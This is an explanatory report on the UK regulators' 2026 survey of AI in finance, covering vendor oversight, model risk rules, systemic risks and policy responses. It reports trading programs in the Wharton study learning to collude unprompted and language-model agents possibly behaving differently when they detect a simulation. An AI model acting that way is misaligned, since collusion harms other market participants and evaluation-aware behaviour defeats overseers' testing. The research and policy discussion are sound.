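Wraight reports that in 2026, 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The question apparently concerned high-materiality systems.

The 24% and the 81% add up to more than 100%, so a few firms must both have deep knowledge and rely on the vendor's assurances. This is sensible, because even a firm with its own experts should ask the supplier for test results and a contract that requires notice of changes. Firms that have only the vendor's assurances are the concern. A contract may let a lender claim compensation if its loan tool fails, but it won't help the lender explain to an applicant why the tool turned her down.

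One way to understand a model is to measure how much each input contributes to its answer. In 2024, 81% of firms using AI used some method of explaining their models, and 64% used *Shapley* explanations. Suppose the loan tool estimates a 10% risk of default for an average applicant. For one particular applicant, the estimate would be 12% based on her income alone, 20% based on her missed payments alone, and 30% based on both.

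Income adds 2 points if the tool receives it first and 10 if it receives it second, an average of 6. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first and 18 if they come second, an average of 14. The two averages add up to the full increase of 20 points, so the lender can tell the applicant that her missed payments counted more than twice as much as her income.

Ten inputs produce 1,024 combinations and 50 produce over a quadrillion, so in practice software estimates the averages from a sample. The lender can do this easily with its own model, but with a supplier's model it may have to pay for every run and may not know all the inputs. The method is also a poor fit for a chatbot, because its input is a conversation rather than a fixed list of facts about a person.

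Firms probably understand less of their high-materiality AI than they did in 2024, because more of it now comes from suppliers. As a rough illustration, suppose that firms have deep knowledge of 77% of their high-materiality in-house systems and 24% of their third-party ones. They would deeply understand about 58% of all high-materiality systems with the 2024 mix (35% third-party) and about 49% with the 2026 mix (53%). The survey's percentages are shares of firms, not systems, so the real figures could be quite different, but a decline is likely unless firms have learned a lot more about the systems they buy.

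There is no good earlier figure to compare this with. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported a "partial understanding" of it, and 34% a "complete understanding". The Bank attributed the gaps largely to third-party models, but each firm gave one answer for all its AI, so firms' understanding of bought and in-house systems can't be compared. "Complete understanding" was also a bold claim for any firm using large language models, since even the developers of these models can't fully explain their outputs.

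A firm can still control a system that it doesn't understand well. A lender, for example, can run test applications through a supplier's model and watch for changes in its recommendations without knowing how the model works. But this requires testing and monitoring after launch, which half of firms don't report doing.

### What happens when a supplier changes the system?

A pre-launch review covers the version of the system that existed at the time. If the supplier later replaces the model, the lender may be using one it has never tested.

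Only 48 firms answered the survey's question about updates to high-materiality systems. Resultsense reports that a quarter of them, about 12, always or usually let such updates go into live use automatically. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 39%. The other 57 full-survey respondents may have no important third-party systems, or may not know how updates reach them.

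Suppose the loan tool reads payslips, and a new version starts to count overtime as part of basic salary. Applicants who worked extra hours before Christmas now appear to have higher regular pay than they do, and the lender offers them loans that they can't afford in March. The tool is as fast as before and nobody complains, so without monitoring, the lender might not discover the mistake until borrowers miss their payments.

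A safer method is to delay the update and run both versions on the same few hundred applications. Staff look at the cases where the answers differ, and the lender switches to the new version once it is satisfied. The lender keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

Delaying updates is also risky. Some updates fix security flaws, and a lender that takes six weeks to test one gives attackers six weeks to exploit the flaw. Suppliers also retire old versions, so the lender may be able to postpone a change but not refuse it. A firm that installs security fixes at once but tests changes to the model first would manage these risks better than one that treats all updates alike. Some of the 12 firms may already do this, since "usually" allows for exceptions.

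If several lenders use the same supplier and accept its updates automatically, a faulty update could cause them all to start misreading payslips at the same time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 similarly says that a faulty update in trading could lead several institutions to miscalculate their risks together.

### Why are the PRA's principles hard to apply to suppliers' models?

Banks had rules for models long before they used chatbots. A bank can lose a lot of money if the model that estimates its loan losses is wrong, or if staff use a good model for the wrong purpose. In 2023 the PRA set out how it expects banks to manage this risk in a supervisory statement, SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect in May 2024.

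The principles apply to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They do not cover insurers or the UK branches of foreign banks, although some of these firms follow similar practices. The principles apply to models built with any technology, from spreadsheets to neural networks.

There are five principles. A bank that wanted to use the loan tool would first have to list it in its model inventory and rate the tool's risk. The board and a named senior manager would be responsible for the bank's overall approach to model risk. The tool's developers would have to choose suitable data, test the tool and document how it works. People independent of the developers would then validate it, and the bank should monitor it in use and validate it again when necessary. The bank would also have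 to limit or adjust the tool where it had weaknesses.

The PRA expects banks to apply the same standard to models they buy as to models they build. In 2026, 54% of respondents reported difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendor-supplied models, and 49% reported difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Some of those respondents must be insurers or other firms that SS1/23 doesn't cover, so they were presumably answering about their own model rules. Wraight describes vendor oversight as the most common governance difficulty.

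A bank can't list a model in its inventory if it doesn't know the model is inside its software. The bank also needs to know whether the training data suits its customers, but the supplier may keep that data secret. Independent validators can't examine the design of a model that they can only reach over the internet. They can test its answers, but people can ask a chatbot endless different questions, and it may answer the same question differently another time. If the supplier updates the model, the validators may have to start testing again.

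A large bank can negotiate for some of this information. A building society with 300 employees is one of thousands of customers and will probably have to accept the standard contract. It can still validate its own use of the model, for example by checking 500 loan recommendations against the decisions of experienced staff, and avoid using the model for decisions it can't check this way. These checks are less thorough than those the bank would run on its own model, but far more thorough than just filing the supplier's certificate.

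The second difficulty, at 49%, covers more systems, including assistants that a bank builds in-house on a rented foundation model. The bank knows its own instructions and data very well but may know little about the underlying model. This could be true of some of the systems that 77% of firms say they know deeply.

It is hard to tell how serious it is that 54% reported a difficulty, because a firm that accepts a supplier's word without trying to validate its model may have found none. The firms to worry about could therefore be among the other 46%. In October 2025 the PRA held two round tables with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it regulates on applying SS1/23 to AI, including independent validation, ongoing monitoring and how to explain models.

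Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that SS1/23 is only one of several existing sets of rules that apply to AI. Others cover outsourcing, operational resilience and senior managers' personal responsibility. WilmerHale adds that the FCA considers senior managers accountable even for outsourced systems. An executive at the lender couldn't excuse the treatment of new arrivals by saying the supplier built the tool.

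### What did the FCA find when it looked for itself?

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, a week before the survey, gives examples of good and poor practice. The FCA drew them from talks with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, where firms can try out AI with the regulator's help. The lab includes the Supercharged Sandbox, for early experiments, and AI Live Testing, for systems that firms are ready to use in real markets.

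Supervision and live testing can give the FCA a better view of some controls than a questionnaire can. If the lender ticks a box saying it monitors its loan tool, the survey counts it as a firm that does. A supervisor can ask for last month's results and find out who read them and what they changed. In live testing, the FCA can learn how the tool behaves with real applicants.

Some of the examples were not checked in this way. FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA was discussing with firms how they oversee AI, monitor outcomes, explain decisions and treat customers fairly. Firms were again describing their own practices in those talks, though the regulator could ask follow-up questions. The firms in the lab volunteered, and supervisors tend to spend more time where they suspect a problem, so the examples don't show how common good or poor practice is. The survey is a better guide to how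 common each is, if firms answered honestly.

The survey and the FCA's guidance seem to point to the same weaknesses. The FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*), and 81% of firms in the survey rely on vendors' assurances. The regulator also urged firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience (Prickett, 2026, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*), but only 39% of firms measure customer impact.

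Lawyers disagree about how much the publication helps. Latham & Watkins, whose analysis appears in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), treats it as practical guidance on governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers. Latham expects closer scrutiny, so it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and have evidence ready. For the lender, a score of 4.6 from its own staff would be poor evidence that applicants are getting good outcomes.

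Other lawyers warned that the FCA was poised to crack down on industry-wide failings it had detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. That would be more firms than answered the survey, but we can't work out a failure rate without knowing how many firms the FCA looked at or how serious the failings were. Law firms also sell advice on avoiding enforcement, so they have a reason to make it sound likely.

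David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Examples do leave this unclear. If the FCA praises a bank for reviewing its chatbot every month, a small broker still doesn't know whether a quarterly review would be enough.

More exact rules would be easier to follow, but they could be unsuitable for some systems. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, argued in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that insurers will have to distinguish between uses of AI and choose controls for each. A monthly review might be excessive for a tool that sorts post and far too infrequent for one that decides claims.

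## What risks do firms and the Bank see?

Firms ranked cyber threats first among risks to the whole financial system. DIGIT reports that 57% rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. Wraight puts the corresponding figures for critical third-party dependencies, meaning reliance on suppliers that firms can't easily do without, at 40% and 63%.

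Both figures rise by 23 percentage points. In 2024, firms scored systemic risks from 1 to 5, and the Bank of England reported that cybersecurity ranked first, critical third-party dependencies second, and common data sets or models third. Firms then expected the risk from third-party dependencies to grow most, but they now seem to expect cyber risk to grow just as much. The comparison is rough because an average score can rise without more firms rating a risk as high.

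Firms gave different answers in 2024 about risks to themselves and their customers. Four of the five highest-scoring risks concerned data, with data privacy, data quality and data security at the top. On average, firms scored these risks slightly above medium and the benefits of AI slightly below. They expected the benefits to grow by 21% over three years and the risks by 9%. If the averages had been 2.8 for benefits and 3.1 for risks, for example, both would reach about 3.4. Equal scores would not mean that the benefits offset the risks, since writing reports faster would do little to make up for the theft of a customer database.

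The 2026 survey also asked about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their own risks over the next two years. This is higher than the 80% partly because it includes firms that expected a moderate impact.

All of these figures are opinions. A building society's security manager knows who has attacked the building society, but has to guess how well 200 other firms would cope. The Bank may also have influenced the manager's answers. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability on 30 June, described how AI agents were transforming cyber risk, markets and payments. The questionnaire opened the following month. When firms and the Bank name the same risks,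 their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached that view separately.

### How could attackers use AI against many firms?

Suppose 60 banks use the same software to let staff log in from home, and the software has a flaw. A gang of skilled criminals can break into two banks a week, because they have to learn each bank's network and find the systems worth attacking. If the banks all install a fix after three weeks, the gang will have broken into six of them. If AI agents did the same work at every bank at once, the gang might break into all 60 in the first week.

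When one bank's payments stop, its customers can often use another card, and other banks can wait a day for the money it owes them. If payments stop at 20 banks at once, wages don't arrive, house purchases fall through, and banks that were relying on incoming payments may run short of cash to make their own. Customers of healthy banks may also withdraw their savings in case their bank is next.

Banks can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. But a bank has to test a fix before installing it to make sure it doesn't break something else, while attackers lose little if an attack fails.

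In its November report, the Bank of England noted recent progress in agents and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a gang runs a downloaded model on its own computers to break into banks, nobody can cut off its access, whereas a company that rents out a model can cut off a customer who does this.

### How could one supplier's fault reach many firms?

Suppose 40 banks each use a fraud-checking system that fails on 1% of days, which is three or four days a year. If every bank has a different supplier and the failures are unrelated, five or more banks will lose their systems on the same day about once every 56 years. If all 40 use the same supplier and its service fails as a whole, they will all lose their systems on the same three or four days a year.

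Each bank has the same number of bad days in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own record would see no difference. It might even prefer the shared supplier if that supplier failed a little less often.

The fault could reach customers within hours. For example, if the supplier changed its model on a Thursday night, the new version might mistake large batches of wages paid on Friday for fraud. The banks would hold the payments until an employee had checked them. A bank with enough staff to check 200 payments a day might have 50,000 waiting, and it couldn't borrow staff from other banks because they would have the same problem. By Saturday, the delays would start to affect shops and landlords.

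Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has similarly warned that one failure could spread through the whole financial system if thousands of firms depend on the same providers, Wraight reports. In October, an industry group rehearsed a disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter.

### What if many agents react in the same way?

Agents can cause trouble together even when none is attacked or faulty. Suppose five funds hold a stock that trades at £100. Each fund has an agent that will sell 100,000 shares if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale lowers the price by £1. Bad news then takes the price to £98.

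| Fund | Its agent sells when the price reaches | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A | £98 | £97 |
| B | £97 | £96 |
| C | £96 | £95 |
| D | £95 | £94 |
| E | £94 | £93 |

The news justified a fall of £2, but the price fell by £7. If all five agents had been set to sell at £98, the price would still have fallen to £93, but faster. If the funds had instead chosen £98, £95, £92, £89 and £86, only fund A would have sold, and the price would have stopped at £97. So agents can cause a slide without being identical, as long as they are similar enough for one sale to set off the next.

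Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. Fund E could test its agent alone and correctly find that a sale moves the price by £1. In the slide, however, the agent sells after four other funds have already pushed the price down.

The example leaves out buyers. A fund that thought the share was worth £98 could buy at £95 and stop the fall, as often happens in real markets. The fall is more dangerous if the likely buyers use similar agents, or if they hold back until the selling is over.

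Investors can move together without AI. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds in many government bond markets use a lot of borrowed money and follow similar strategies. When some of them cut their positions this year, they apparently contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs, although UK government bonds were little affected. AI could make such episodes faster, and more common if funds that used to make decisions differently start using the same model. Breeden warned in June that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

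If customers let AI agents manage their savings, a rumour about a bank could lead thousands of agents to withdraw deposits in an afternoon. The bank might be able to raise £3 billion by selling assets over three weeks, but not in a few hours. Business Quarter reports that the FPC is concerned about deposits and investments moving faster, because firms and regulators would have less time to respond.

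### Can trading programs learn to collude?

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs that learn by trial and error would stop competing with each other, even though the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. The paper is often called the Wharton study, after the American business school where two of the three researchers work.

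In the main version of the simulated market, two programs receive an asset's true value in each round of trading. Other traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors buys less as the price rises. A market maker, a dealer that takes the other side of trades, sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and the random traders.

Suppose the asset is usually worth £100 but is worth £112 today, and every 1,000 units that the programs buy raise the price by £1. Without any random orders, the results would be:

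| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 | £13,500 |

The programs earn the most in total if both hold back, but each can earn more by cheating on the other. If both cheat, they end up competing. Members of human cartels have the same problem and usually have to talk to each other to solve it.

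The programs used Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each of 15 order sizes in 3,100 situations. A situation consisted of the last round's price and value, and the current value. The programs began by choosing orders at random and updated their tables after every trade. Over time they experimented less and more often chose the order with the highest estimated profit. They tried each order size about 1.3 million times through random experiments alone. The researchers ran 1,000 separate simulations for each set of conditions.

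In a wide range of conditions, the programs learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing. Other traders were worse off. Prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately, and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. In the example, the price ends up £6 below the true value when both programs hold back, compared with £4 when they compete.

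How the programs learned to collude depended on the amount of random trading. When there was little of it and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, the programs learned to punish cheating. For example, a price of £107.50 instead of £106 would show that somebody had bought too much. Both programs would then trade aggressively and earn less, so cheating wasn't worthwhile.

Heavy random trading hides cheating, because a high price may just mean that other people happened to buy. The researchers proved that even perfectly rational traders couldn't keep up a cartel by punishing cheaters in such a market. The programs held back anyway, because of a learning flaw the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

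Suppose both programs buy 4,000 units and the random traders buy 6,000. The price rises to £114, which is £2 more than the asset is worth, and each program loses £8,000. The loss was bad luck, but a program may then lower its estimate of the profit from large orders so much that it never places them again, and the estimate stays too low. Good luck has less lasting effect because the program keeps placing the order until its average profit falls to a realistic level. Both programs end up trading too cautiously, which earns them more than if both traded aggressively.

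Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in a Bloomberg opinion article, *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025). He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the paper and asked how there could be a secret agreement without any agreement. His point about the word is fair and would matter in court, but it matters less to a pension fund that gets a worse price. Traders with private information do normally buy cautiously to avoid giving it away, but the researchers' benchmark for competition already includes that caution, as with the 4,000 units in the example, and the programs traded even more cautiously.

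A better reason for doubt is that all the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers say this played an important part in both kinds of collusion, though it wasn't strictly necessary. They argue that real firms might also end up with similar systems, either because they build on the same underlying models or because better algorithms would set off a race that wiped out everyone's profits. The first reason is plausible because few companies supply the largest models. The second is less convincing, because a hedge fund with a better algorithm could make a lot of money before its competitors caught up, and would probably not give that up to protect their profits.

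In the researchers' theory, collusion also falls as the number of informed traders grows, and a real market may have hundreds. But giving the programs more information about past trading strengthened the collusion based on punishment, so more advanced systems would not necessarily compete harder.

### What is Project Logos?

The colluding programs in the Wharton study traded too little, but in a market slide the danger is that AI agents all sell at once. The Bank of England is studying that danger with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They are building a simulated market in which AI agents manage investment portfolios, as BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes.

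These agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets, so if two of them behave alike, it is because of what happened in the simulation. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text before they start trading, and much of that text is the same from one model to another. Ten agents might therefore all respond to a report of unexpectedly high inflation by selling government bonds, even if they have never traded with each other.

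The researchers will compare the language-model agents with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules. They will focus on how the agents interpret information, divide their money between investments and respond to limits over time. They also want to find out which conditions make portfolio managers' decisions more or less alike. The BIS plans to study what happens under stress and whether interventions change how the agents behave.

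The partners are considering circuit breakers and emergency stop switches for the whole market, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* ("AI: Bank of England official says rise of agents could trigger market crash"), a Hong Kong newspaper's report on Breeden's speech. A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. In the example of the five funds, a pause at £96 would stop the slide before funds C, D and E sold. The pause would only help if someone used it to check whether the news justified the fall. If the agents kept the same instructions, fund C would sell as soon as trading resumed.

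Project Logos was still under way in June 2026, and its first product will be a proof of concept with a report.

### What can a simulation show about real markets?

Simulations are good at showing that something can happen and what it depends on. For example, they have shown that programs can collude without communicating. Calvano and colleagues found this in 2020 with learning algorithms in a simpler setting with no randomness, as Dou and colleagues note, and the Wharton study found it in markets with random trading and private information as well. Researchers can also repeat the same simulated crash a thousand times and change one thing, such as how many funds use the same model, which they can't do with the London Stock Exchange.

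Estimating a probability from a simulation is much harder. The researchers chose how many agents there were, how much money they had and what news they received, so eight crashes in ten simulated markets don't mean that real markets have an 80% chance of crashing. A simulation may also exaggerate a fall in prices if it leaves out the fund managers who switch off a program that is losing money, or understate it if it leaves out the lenders who ask funds for their money back at the worst moment.

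Language models create a further difficulty because an agent that can detect that it is in a simulation might trade more carefully than it would with real money. Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who behave differently when someone is watching, 信報財經新聞 reports. An agent's training data may also include accounts of the crash that the researchers are simulating, including how it ended.

The Wharton study gives regulators good reason to look for signs of collusion, but little evidence that collusion is already happening. To look for it, they would need records of real orders and need to know which programs placed them.

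### How has the FPC's view changed?

The FPC set out its view of AI in a paper in April 2025. That October, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He mentioned herding and closer links between important markets as possible risks, and said the committee should also ask whether it was wrong.

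The Bank's tone has since become more urgent. In April 2026 it told a committee of MPs that it was using scenarios and simulations to test the risks, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By September the FPC was saying that technology was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). On 12 November, Jakubowski reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. The warning is about what could happen, so it doesn't contradict his description of conditions a year earlier. But agents had improved a lot in between, which gave him more reason to issue it.

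The Bank of England says in its Financial Stability Report of 26 November that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly" and that shared dependencies can make disruption worse. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) also cites recent incidents as evidence that individual AI agents and groups of interacting agents are hard to control.

The committee is less worried about what agents do in finance today. Business Quarter reports that it considers their use in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. This fits the survey, in which at most 9% of firms expected to let agents trade or make payments within a year. Agents could cause harm even if each one does what its owner intended, as in the example of the five funds.

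The FPC also discussed agents that act for consumers. Some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. If a customer asks an agent to book a £90 hotel room and it pays £900, the bank has to work out which system made the payment, who it was acting for and what it had permission to do. Nobody has settled who should compensate the customer if the agent made the mistake.

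The FPC is also concerned that companies are borrowing heavily to build AI data centres, through financing it describes as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". Even a bank that uses no AI could lose money if it lent to a data-centre company whose customers stopped paying. An outage at a large AI company could also make investors doubt its future earnings, so banks could lose a service and money on their loans in the same week. The committee thinks these connections make it more likely that several things will go wrong together.

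### Could the survey detect these risks?

A survey of individual firms can identify some of the conditions for a system-wide problem. If the regulators ask each firm to name its suppliers, as they did in 2024, they can combine the answers to see which suppliers many firms share, which no single firm could do. In the example of the 40 banks, each bank would report the same number of failures whether they all used the same supplier or 40 different ones, but the suppliers' names would show the difference.

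Attacks are harder to anticipate with a survey, because it doesn't cover the attackers. Firms can report their concerns and defences, but whether 20 banks could recover in the same week depends on factors outside any one bank, such as how many specialists are available to help. The Bank's 2027 stress test, which will include a frontier AI scenario, is better suited to assessing this. According to Business Quarter, it will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond and restore their services.

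The share of firms involved is a poor guide to the danger from trading agents. The nine firms out of 105 could be small wealth managers with a few million pounds each, or banks that handle much of the trading in UK government bonds. The regulators would need to know how much money the agents control, which models they use and what would make them sell.

The firms may not know the answer to the last question. The five funds in the example could give a supervisor their selling prices because somebody had set them. An agent built on a language model may have no such number, only a general instruction to protect clients from large losses. The supervisor would learn more by giving every firm's agent the same bad news in a test and counting how many tried to sell.

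## What have the regulators and Parliament done about AI in finance?

The UK has no AI-specific rules for financial firms, according to *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. The regulators apply their existing rules. If a lender turns down people who would have repaid, the FCA can ask it the same questions whether an employee, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the decisions.

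Two sets of rules matter most. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith and prevent foreseeable harm, according to a Treasury minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026). Linklaters suggests that this could push firms to tell customers when they use AI and to check that it doesn't discriminate against vulnerable people. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a firm. The FCA can fine an executive or ban her from the industry if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks must also follow the PRA's model risk principles.

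One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define AI. The regulators have found that hard even in their own surveys, whose definition of it has changed since 2022. If an insurer's duties to its customers depended on a definition of AI, it could escape some of those duties by changing its software.

The disadvantage is that general rules leave a lot for firms to work out. A lender may accept that it has to prevent foreseeable harm but still not know whether, or how often, to compare acceptance rates between groups.

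### What did the Treasury Committee ask for?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. It wrote to AI providers that September and had their answers by October, according to Parliament's record of the inquiry. In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee criticised the regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach. According to the law firm HFW, the MPs were concerned that the regulators were not "doing enough" about the risks and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm.

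The committee made three main recommendations:

- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance, by a set deadline, on how the rules on consumer protection and personal accountability apply to AI.
- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests specifically about AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that AI causes.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The FPC should monitor progress and, if necessary, formally recommend that the Treasury speed up.

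None of these recommendations calls for an AI law. The MPs wanted the regulators to explain the existing rules and test firms against AI shocks, and they wanted the Treasury to use a power that Parliament had already given it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how quickly the authorities should act and how specific they should be.

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all responded to the select committee's recommendations, which are not binding. The committee published the responses on 16 April.

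### How did the Bank defend itself?

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description in a letter of 1 April (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She argued that the Bank had been working on AI for years and that its rules were flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

Her evidence began with the 2022 discussion paper, in which the Bank and the FCA set out how their rules applied to AI. She wrote that many respondents to the paper saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. But in the survey published the same month, almost half of firms said that PRA or FCA rules constrained their use of machine learning. The two findings can both be true, because the groups of respondents were different and a rule that slows a lender down may also keep its model safe.

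Breeden also said the FPC monitors four areas across the whole system: AI in banks' and insurers' core financial decisions, AI in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyber threats. The committee had found no sign that firms were using generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but thought the risks could grow rapidly.

Much of the other work she listed involved industry. In the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025, people from the public and private sectors study problems such as dependence on a few model providers. An industry taskforce produced a standard way to divide security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two scenarios of attacks using AI for firms to rehearse. The Bank also held three round tables with banks and insurers, who supported the PRA's approach. Their support is weak evidence that the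 approach protects customers, since firms would bear the cost of any new rules.

The survey was part of this defence. Breeden presented the coming fourth edition as "crucial ongoing insight" into how firms use AI, which the Bank needed to manage risks that might emerge. But a survey every two years is a slow way to monitor risks that could grow rapidly. The 2024 edition had no detailed questions on agents, and by July 2026, 80% of full-survey respondents had deployed agents. If the next edition comes out in autumn 2028, the regulators will need other sources to find out when agents start making payments in large numbers.

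Many of Breeden's examples consist of studying AI and talking to firms about it, so an MP could accept all of them and still call the approach "wait and see". Waiting for evidence can be sensible, because rules written for chatbots in 2023 might not have covered the AI agents of 2026, but it works only if the regulators know what evidence would lead them to act. Breeden promised that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified", but she gave no threshold for acting, such as a share of payments that agents initiate.

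The Bank partly accepted the committee's recommendations. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank has since decided to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test. She also wrote that Treasury officials were gathering evidence on critical third parties. The first four designations followed in July, well within the committee's deadline, but none of the companies designated so far is mainly an AI model maker.

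### What did the FCA and the Treasury say?

*Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the FCA and the Treasury rejected the label too. The FCA argued that its rules on conduct, governance, internal controls and consumer protection already covered AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow, it pointed to a 2024 document explaining how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime applied, and to a year of extensive talks with industry. It also cited its Supercharged Sandbox, where firms can experiment with real-world data and powerful computers.

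The sandbox helps the firms that get into it, but a credit broker with 12 employees and a ready-made chatbot may never apply. The broker still needs to know what the Consumer Duty requires of that chatbot, and general guidance would help firms like this most. The examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published in October provide some of that guidance.

The Treasury replied that it wanted AI adopted safely, not at any cost. It did not accept that the existing framework was ineffective, but agreed that the framework would need continuous review as the technology changed. The government had taken the same position in a parliamentary answer soon after the MPs' report, describing the framework as "capable of ensuring the effective regulation of the use of AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*.

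### Which side do the survey's findings support?

The regulators can point to the limits firms still place on AI. Only two of the 105 full-survey respondents had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. This fits the FPC's view in April that advanced AI did not yet present a systemic risk. Nearly every firm also had an AI policy and reviewed systems before launch, so firms evidently know they are responsible for the AI they use.

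The committee can point out that, after launch, about half of the firms monitored their AI systems and 39% measured the effect on customers. The Consumer Duty is about outcomes for customers, so a firm that doesn't measure them will find it hard to show that it meets the duty, unless it uses AI only for internal work.

The most useful finding for the MPs is that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models. The regulators' case depends on firms being able to apply existing rules, including these principles, to new technology. The difficulty doesn't mean that the rules are wrong. Where a supplier won't explain its model, a duty on the supplier to share information would help more than guidance for firms.

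The survey supports the request for practical guidance better than the wider charge that the regulators are exposing the public to harm. The regulators asked firms about their controls, but didn't ask customers whether they had been denied a loan or an insurance payout because of AI. The results also describe July 2026, six months after the committee's report, and firms may have improved their controls or taken on riskier uses in between.

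### What did the Mills Review find?

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail (consumer) financial services into the 2030s and beyond. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that the review followed the MPs' criticism of regulators.

The joint survey covers the AI that firms use. The Mills Review also looked at the AI that their customers use, and found that one in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them, especially about debt, pensions and investments. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, although few realised that they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice was bad.

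The UK government used these findings eight days later in its Financial Services AI Adoption Plan. Only about 9% of adults receive regulated financial advice, so general-purpose AI could help many people who would otherwise get none. But the rules treat similar advice differently depending on where it comes from. Suppose a woman with £20,000 in savings asks a chatbot whether to pay it into her pension. The chatbot can recommend an amount. If her bank's assistant did the same, the bank would probably be giving regulated advice and would have to make sure the recommendation suited her. So the chatbot may give her a more specific answer than her bank would, even though the company behind it owes her less protection.

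### What is in the government's AI Adoption Plan?

The plan of 14 July contains ten recommendations for regulators, industry and the government itself. They are not commitments, and some are only to "consider" or "explore" an idea.

To deal with AI advice, the government recommended that the FCA review how general-purpose chatbots affect consumers and competition, then work with the government on a response. It also suggested that the industry agree on simple wording to tell people whether the AI guidance they are reading is regulated. The wording would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to lose from it could leave it out.

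The government found that firms strongly preferred the current approach over an AI-specific regime. But firms found the guidance scattered and hard to navigate, and wanted to know how the Consumer Duty, model risk management and accountability applied to real uses of AI. The Treasury Committee had asked for similar clarity in January. The government recommended that the regulators provide clear joint information, perhaps through a single support hub.

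Another recommendation is a voluntary assurance scheme to help firms check their suppliers. An independent assessor would examine an AI model against agreed standards, and firms and regulators could rely on the certificate as evidence of basic checks. If 60 lenders buy the same loan tool, one thorough assessment could replace 60 questionnaires, and the assessor might get answers that a small lender couldn't. But if the assessor missed a fault, all 60 lenders would miss it. Each lender would still have to check that the tool suited its own customers.

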